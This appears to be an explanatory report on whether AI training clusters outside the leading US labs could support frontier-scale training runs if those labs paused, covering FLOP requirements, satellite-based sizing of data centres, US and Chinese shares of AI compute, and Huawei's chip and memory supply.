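# Frontier-scale AI training clusters outside the leading US labs

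## What a frontier training run demands of a cluster

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the world's most capable AI models. It runs for weeks or months on a cluster, a large group of specialised AI chips connected by a high-speed network. The United States has more large AI data centres than any other country, and the biggest of them serve a handful of American developers. China, Malaysia, the Gulf states, several European countries, Japan, South Korea and India also have or are building large AI data centres. Whether any of these could support a frontier run depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, how they are connected and who controls them.

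On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. He considers six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That worry is partly about hardware, because overtaking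 a paused American developer requires somewhere to train.

"The leading US labs" are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Epoch AI (2026), a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates the computing capacity of these five because it believes they have the most. All five could stop in three ways, each of which would leave different hardware available to everyone else.

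In a voluntary stop, the labs themselves halt training. Individual labs have already paused briefly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The chips would remain in service, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so Oracle or Amazon could in principle lease the same machines to another customer.

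In a government halt, the US government forbids frontier training on all US-controlled hardware, including American companies' data centres abroad. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says pacing could apply in the United States alone or internationally, and sees a case for starting with domestic regulation. Under a domestic rule, foreign-owned clusters could continue frontier training. In a halt with a cut-off, the United States also stops supplying chips and technical support to foreign-owned clusters. Existing machines would probably keep running for a time, but their owners could no longer count on American replacements, repairs or software updates.

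### How the chips share the work

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Training sets their values. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the core of the process as training a predictor on a very large body of data. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual next words, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

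This stage, pretraining, is the one Anthropic has delayed. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter used for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. Two are for predicting the next token and four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses one trillion parameters per token and reads 170 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^27 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the AI chip the industry commonly uses as a unit of comparison, would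 take more than 50,000 years to do this at a realistic speed.

Memory rules out a single chip even sooner. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. If a model has ten trillion total parameters at one byte each, the weights alone fill 125 H100s. The working data of training takes several times more memory than the weights.

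Developers therefore split the model across a group of chips and run many such groups side by side, each on different text. Chips within a group exchange intermediate results constantly during a step. At the end of each step, all the groups pool their adjustments to keep every copy of the model identical before the next step begins. The whole cluster can run only as fast as its slowest link allows, and one failed chip can hold up all the others. A country's total stock of AI chips is thus a poor guide to the largest run it could host, because chips in scattered server rooms with slow connections between them cannot do the work of the same number on one fast network.

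All these machines need electricity in one place. The usual measure is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates about 1,450 watts for each installed H100, including its share of servers and networking. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the H100's rated speed, so a site with newer chips can do much more training with the same grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the IT power.

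### From chips to FLOP

Clusters use different chips, so comparing them requires a common unit. A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. For chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

No run achieves the rated speed throughout, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. The share they do achieve is the utilisation. The size of the run that a cluster can complete is then:

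total FLOP = H100e × 2 × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds

Over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100e at 30% utilisation performs about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of H100e it needs. The table lists that number for three run sizes useful as thresholds for judging a cluster. The power column assumes GB200 chips and the 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic.

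| Run size (FLOP) | H100e, 100 days, 8-bit at 30% | H100e, 100 days, 16-bit at 40% | H100e, 270 days, 8-bit at 30% | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 97,000 | 146,000 | 36,000 | 80 MW |
| 10^27 | 195,000 | 293,000 | 72,000 | 160 MW |
| 10^28 | 1.95 million | 2.93 million | 720,000 | 1,610 MW |

An independent estimate is close to the middle row. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that a 10^27 run would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

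The 16-bit column matters because many developers still train in 16-bit. Arithmetic with 16 binary digits per number is more precise and easier to keep stable, but an H100 performs it at only half its 8-bit speed. A run that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak therefore achieves 20% of the 8-bit rating, and it needs 50% more chips than a run that achieves 30% of that rating. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) studied the models of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found only one model, MiniMax-M2, that used 8-bit training.

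Utilisation can also fall well below these figures. For the H800, an Nvidia chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and interconnect, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of the 16-bit peak in pretraining. At 15%, a 10^27 run lasting 100 days would need about 780,000 H100e, four times the number in the table's first column. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, at most about 20%, because the chips spend much of that stage generating the model's attempts. H100e counts are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a cluster can do, particularly where its chips have slow memory or interconnect.

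### How long a run can last

The 100-day assumption follows common practice. The forum user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to leaked data that Transformer cites.

A developer short of chips can train for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also finds an economic limit of about nine months, which training runs would reach around 2027 if the trend continued.

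If a run must finish on a fixed date, starting earlier gives the cluster more days of computing but commits the developer to older algorithms and chips. This trade-off limits how long a run should last. If the value of a day's computing grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of length *T* yields an amount proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing for the money each year. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's published median of 8.6 months, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

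A stop by the leading US labs could raise the limit on run length. Much of the pressure to keep runs short comes from fast progress in algorithms, and these labs account for a good deal of that progress. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of three, the same calculation would put the best run length at about 14 months. A follower with too few chips for a 100-day run would then lose less by training for longer, though it would still have to keep the cluster working on one job for more than a year.

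### Why these three run sizes

The lowest threshold, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, corresponds to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4's training run was still the largest with a public estimate in mid-2026. A cluster that meets this threshold could repeat that run about a year and a half after the original.

Forum estimates put the pretraining compute of the largest models of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. They rely on guesses about how much power each lab assigned to pretraining and how long it ran, so an error in either guess carries over into the estimate. The figure is plausible because the labs had enough chips, but no developer has confirmed it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that the institute has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The pretraining compute of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest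 public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026, therefore has to be inferred.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from 13 OpenAI models that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed problems in its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up on chips it already had. Only the scaling up adds FLOP, so one cannot infer the size of the runs from the loss curve.

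The highest threshold, 10^28, represents the next generation, at twenty times Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, a twentyfold increase takes a little under two years, so the first run of this size would come around the middle of 2027.

### The largest US sites

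The world's five largest AI data centres by computing capacity are all in the United States. The figures below come from Epoch AI's public dataset, which is based on satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. The last column applies the formula to a training run that uses the whole site, in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation.

| Site | Hardware owner | IT power | H100e | Days for a 10^28 run |
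|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 132 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 191 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 238 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 253 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 253 |

Each of these sites has at least 3.9 times the capacity that a 10^27 run needs, and Colossus 2 could finish one in about two weeks. None has the 1.95 million H100e needed to complete a 10^28 run, the next generation's scale, in 100 days, but each of the five American sites could complete one on its own within nine months.

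A cluster can have more power than another but less computing capacity. New Carlisle has 213 MW more than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity, because it relies on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing capacity per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A gigawatt figure in a press release is therefore a poor guide to a cluster's capacity for training unless the type of chip is also known.

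The days in the table are also minimums, because the largest single job a site can run may be much smaller than its total capacity suggests. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, typically within 10 km, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Some sites also have several tenants. For example, SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, agreed in 2026 to rent all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The same caution applies to clusters abroad.

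### What the labs have in total

A lab's whole fleet is spread over many sites. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These total about 6.1 million, probably less than half of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide at the time.

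The estimates differ in reliability. OpenAI's is among the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic's depends largely on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. Google DeepMind's has a wide 90% range, from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

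These totals are a year old, and the labs have kept growing. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to increase about fourfold over the year, which would give Anthropic close to 5 million H100e at the end of 2026 and OpenAI about 7 million. Spending has risen too, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

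### Most research computing goes to experiments

Labs need far more computing capacity than their largest training run uses, because that run is a small part of the work. Before it begins, a developer tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. Using Hong Kong stock market listing documents, they estimate 22.6% for MiniMax, which had a budget of $141 million, and 12.3% for Z.ai, which had a budget of $216 million. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

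A 10^27 run takes 195,000 H100e for 100 days, or about 53,000 H100e for a full year. A developer that carried out one such run a year and divided its budget as OpenAI did in 2024 would need roughly 560,000 H100e year-round for research and development, or about 240,000 if it divided its budget as MiniMax did. Serving users takes additional computing, and at OpenAI in 2025 it took about as much as research and training combined.

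The same pressures explain why developers hesitate to devote their fleets to one run even when they have enough chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and a 10^27 run would have occupied about half of them for three months. Given the company's other needs for those chips, You told Transformer, this "would be pretty irresponsible". A government that wanted a single very large model and had few users to serve might accept the trade-off.

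A follower may also need fewer experiments, because it can read published research, analyse the leaders' models, train on their outputs, or simply learn from their success that an approach works. MiniMax's high ratio is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's, MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its video models, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the point. Any saving depends on having someone ahead to learn from. If the leading US labs stopped advancing, a developer with one large cluster could copy most of the methods needed to match their last models, but it would have to run its own experiments to go beyond them.

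## How clusters abroad are measured, and their share of the world's AI compute

Data centre operators rarely publish how many AI chips a site holds, so most figures for clusters outside the United States are third-party estimates. Researchers estimate the size of individual clusters from satellite images and documents, and they estimate totals for companies and countries by tracing chips through sales and customs records.

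### Sizing a site from outside

The first task is to find the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, third-party databases and social media posts as starting points. Public directories of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so satellite images serve as an independent check. The images can also pinpoint a site whose location is only roughly known. For example, after reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their likeness to an Amazon site in Indiana.

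An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, except for the cooling equipment around it or on its roof, the rows of backup diesel generators, and the electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

Permits give more detail about a site's power. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the total capacity approximates the site's peak power, although this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Whether permits are published varies between American counties and even more between countries, so researchers studying sites abroad often have to rely more on the images.

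Cooling equipment is the best visible clue to power, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The researchers count the units in an image and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

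The overhead term allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model's estimate of their combined capacity was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit.

The last step converts power into chips. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. A Microsoft building that opened in spring 2025, for example, probably holds Nvidia B200s. The number of chips is then:

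chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

The chips' rated speed then gives the site's H100e.

### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 100 MW therefore probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Where Epoch could compare its cooling model's predictions with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

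Larger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so the model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such errors. The six sources for Stargate Abilene in Texas give between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

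In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dataset covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. According to the *Methodology* for its chip sales data, Epoch AI starts with the reported revenue of Nvidia and AMD and divides it among their products using estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, it uses press reports and earnings commentary from Broadcom, which supplies the chips.

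### A worked example: Alibaba's Zhangbei site

Zhangbei is a windy, sunny county in Hebei province that China's government favours for data centres because of its renewable power. Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, began building there in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. By September 2025, power lines ran to a large substation and the new chillers on Buildings 1 to 3 looked complete, so Epoch AI counted those three buildings as operating, with 85 MW of IT power.

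The next image was taken in late December 2025, after snowfall. All six buildings had their chillers, but snow lay in the fan openings of some units on Buildings 4 and 5. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle and the clear ones working. Epoch AI kept its estimate at 85 MW for late December and raised it to 169 MW from early January, when it expected the upgrade of Buildings 4 to 6 to be finished. The second half of the site's capacity is a reasonable expectation, but no published image confirms it.

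Epoch AI estimates that the site uses the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The H20's rated 8-bit speed is about 15% of the H100's, but each H20 at this site takes about 790 watts, including its share of servers and networking, which is more than half of what an H100 needs. The 169 MW would support roughly 213,000 H20s, equivalent to 32,000 H100e.

At 30% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about ten months to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) and about 20 months for one of 10^27 FLOP. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, the same 169 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, enough to complete the larger run in 100 days. For an actual site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW and 199,000 H100e, which is 40% more power than Zhangbei and six times the computing capacity.

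The assumption about chips therefore matters more than the measurement of power. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, Zhangbei's capacity could be anywhere from 23,000 to 45,000 H100e. If the buildings held H100s instead of H20s, it would be about 117,000 H100e, and the chillers would look the same in satellite images. The site's estimated cost of $6.4 billion can't be used to check which chips it holds, because Epoch AI calculates cost from power, at $38 billion per gigawatt regardless of the chips.

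### Location, ownership and use

A country's share of AI compute can be measured by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. For example, a server in Malaysia can belong to a Singaporean company and train a model for a developer in Beijing. Researchers quoted in Kobie's *$200 billion to build a data center?* caution that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many customers work remotely through cloud services.

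| Measure | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | 72% | about 10% | Acquired since 2022 |
| Who owns them | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Who uses them | under half (five leading labs only) | no comparable estimate | End of 2025 |

The location figures come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026 and summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Packaging joins a processor to its memory. Most chips therefore cross a border on the way to a data centre and leave a customs record. Chips that China makes for itself may not leave one, so Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production.

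The American share is rising, and reached 78% of the capacity acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but the average chip there has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips.

That leaves about 18% of computing capacity for every other country, including Malaysia, the Gulf states, all of Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If the same share applied to that total, these countries would have had around 3.6 million H100e. That is nearly twice what a 100-day training run of 10^28 FLOP needs, but the capacity would be spread across many countries, owners and sites.

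Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100e, most of it in TPUs. The 71% is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, since the five companies also have data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear as owners.

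Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. This is about half the share located in China. The two figures cover different periods, and smuggled chips may account for some of the gap, because the ownership data exclude them. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise the Chinese-owned share to 8–9%.

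Use is the hardest of the three to measure. The share of the five leading US labs depends on how much of the hardware sold by the end of 2025 was already running. If hardware takes three months to go from sale to operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in service, and the labs' 6.1 million made up 38% of that. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in service and the labs' share was about half. Epoch AI has not yet published equivalent figures for Chinese developers. *AI Chip Users* attributes this to Epoch AI's greater familiarity with the American industry, not to a judgement that the Chinese labs matter less.

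These differences explain why published ratios of US to Chinese compute disagree. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1, while *America and China* (Dan Wang, Freedom Frequency) puts it at roughly 7 to 1. Epoch AI's location shares also give about 7 to 1, but its ownership shares give about 14 to 1, even though they cover only five American companies. Epoch AI's older count of GPU clusters, from May 2025, put about three-quarters of capacity in the United States and 15% in China, or 5 to 1.

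The appropriate measure depends on whether the leading US labs stop voluntarily or the US government orders a halt. A voluntary stop would leave half or more of the world's AI compute capacity unaffected, while a government halt would cover at least the 71% that the hyperscalers own, regardless of location.

### What the data miss

Smuggled chips are the best-known omission. Smuggling sometimes shows up in customs data as a mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not identify individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of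 restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China. Their total value was only about $13.4 million because the analysis covered six months of government records and counted only chips named in them.

Legitimate Chinese clusters are also hard to count. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare countries but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the opacity of China's computing infrastructure. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

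Small sites can go uncounted in any country. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, though the minimum is lower outside the United States, and it mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, also show no obvious cooling equipment from above, and one such building can house tens of thousands of chips. These gaps matter for the lowest of the three thresholds, since 80 MW of GB200s would be enough for a 5 × 10^26 run in 100 days. A site capable of a 10^28 run in the same time would need about 1,600 MW and is much less likely to be missed.

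Announced projects pose the opposite problem, because press reports often include capacity that nobody has begun to build. Epoch AI adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, so most of its forecasts cover only the next two or three years. Schedules can still slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* nevertheless projects that the site will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, more than any other in the dataset.

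The figures also go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips added during 2026 would make up about 70% of the year-end total, and the ownership shares above include none of them.

Capacity figures do not show how much a site is used or by whom. According to Epoch AI, average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of the maximum because of idle time and maintenance. The contracts that divide the machines among customers are often secret. Epoch AI lists Alibaba as only the "likely" user of Zhangbei and marks Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as "speculative", although it knows who owns the chips at both sites.

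## Where Chinese developers get their chips

The AI chips in China come from Huawei and other domestic makers, from Nvidia and AMD under US export rules, and from smugglers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up what each source had supplied by about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
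| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |

The medians add up to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had sold worldwide. Chinese companies rent roughly another million H100e abroad, a practice that a new US rule restricts, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

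Even if every AI chip in China could be joined in one network, the total would fall slightly short of the 1.95 million H100e needed to complete a 10^28 run in 100 days. Many of the chips are also poorly suited to training. The H20, which makes up nearly half of the legally purchased capacity, has slow arithmetic but fast memory, so it is better suited to serving users than to training. 1.5 million H20s amount to only 224,000 H100e.

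Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic capacity, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with 470,000 chips, but together they are only about as fast as 70,000 H100s.

### Logic dies

An Ascend chip consists of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged with memory. The 910C has two logic dies and 128 GB of memory.

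Many of Huawei's early dies came from TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

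SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now has to supply the dies. Export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, so it makes its best chips on older machines that need several passes for each layer. The extra passes slow production and raise the risk of defects. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect because they have more area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026.

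SMIC has enough capacity despite these losses. Patel and colleagues estimate that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Less than 10% of that capacity would yield more than a million Ascend dies.

Estimates of finished chips differ widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a US Commerce Department statement that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues put that year's Ascend output at 805,000, and Epoch AI's figure is nearly the same. The higher figures include chips with foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, so China alone could have made far fewer than 800,000 chips.

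### Why memory is the tightest constraint in 2026

US controls on selling HBM to China took full effect on 31 December 2024, four weeks after the government announced them. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, according to Patel and colleagues. Earlier shipments and stacks from other suppliers brought China's stockpile to about 13 million.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks, which hold 208 million GB in total at 16 GB each. It estimates that Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB, allowing for the 20% of chips that fail in packaging. Huawei's remaining 45 million GB could support another 280,000 910Cs. Using smuggled HBM in 2025 had saved enough of the stockpile for about 150,000 more.

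Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. The H100e column below uses rated speeds of about 0.77 H100e for the 910C and 0.5 for both versions of the 950.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
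| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can process about 250,000 wafers a month but uses almost all of them for ordinary memory. It used about 5,000 a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and was due to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so much of that increase will not reach Huawei until 2027.

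In a forecast published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues estimated that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure is close, but it is not independent confirmation because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates. Patel and colleagues also estimated that China would have enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, so memory limits output far more than SMIC does.

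Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the shortage. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's, but Huawei designed it to process users' prompts, which requires less memory speed than generating answers. Excluding the 950PR leaves 750,000 chips made in 2026, or about 500,000 H100e.

Epoch AI rates the 910C on its 16-bit speed because the chip does not natively support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, a 10^27 FLOP training run requires 293,000 H100e for 100 days. The 430,000 910Cs made in 2026 would just meet that requirement if one buyer had them all and achieved 40% utilisation. Huawei's immature software makes that level of utilisation difficult to reach.

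### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, about 25 times Huawei's 880,000. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, the gap would be about 200 times. Epoch AI divides this larger gap into two factors:

gap in compute output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per GB of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. By 2028 its lead in HBM falls to 11 times, as CXMT raises its HBM production to 100,000 wafers a month and fewer stacks fail. But its lead in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its lead in total compute is about 100 times.

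The second factor grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies per package, and either makes manufacturing failures more likely. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic two years earlier, on a denser process.

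The ninefold figure is less certain than the memory figures because it depends on Rubin Ultra, an unreleased Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 256 GB of memory, but early reports gave 1 TB, which would cut its compute per gigabyte to about a quarter. The comparison also looks better for Huawei when based on memory speed, where the gap falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

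Huawei's output could be a small fraction of Nvidia's and still be enough for a particular training run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Two years of that output would be enough to complete a 10^28 FLOP run in 100 days, and less than one year's output would be enough to complete it in 270 days. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but several times what a 10^28 FLOP run requires.

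### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and three months later assured Nvidia that they could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 because large orders never came, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call.

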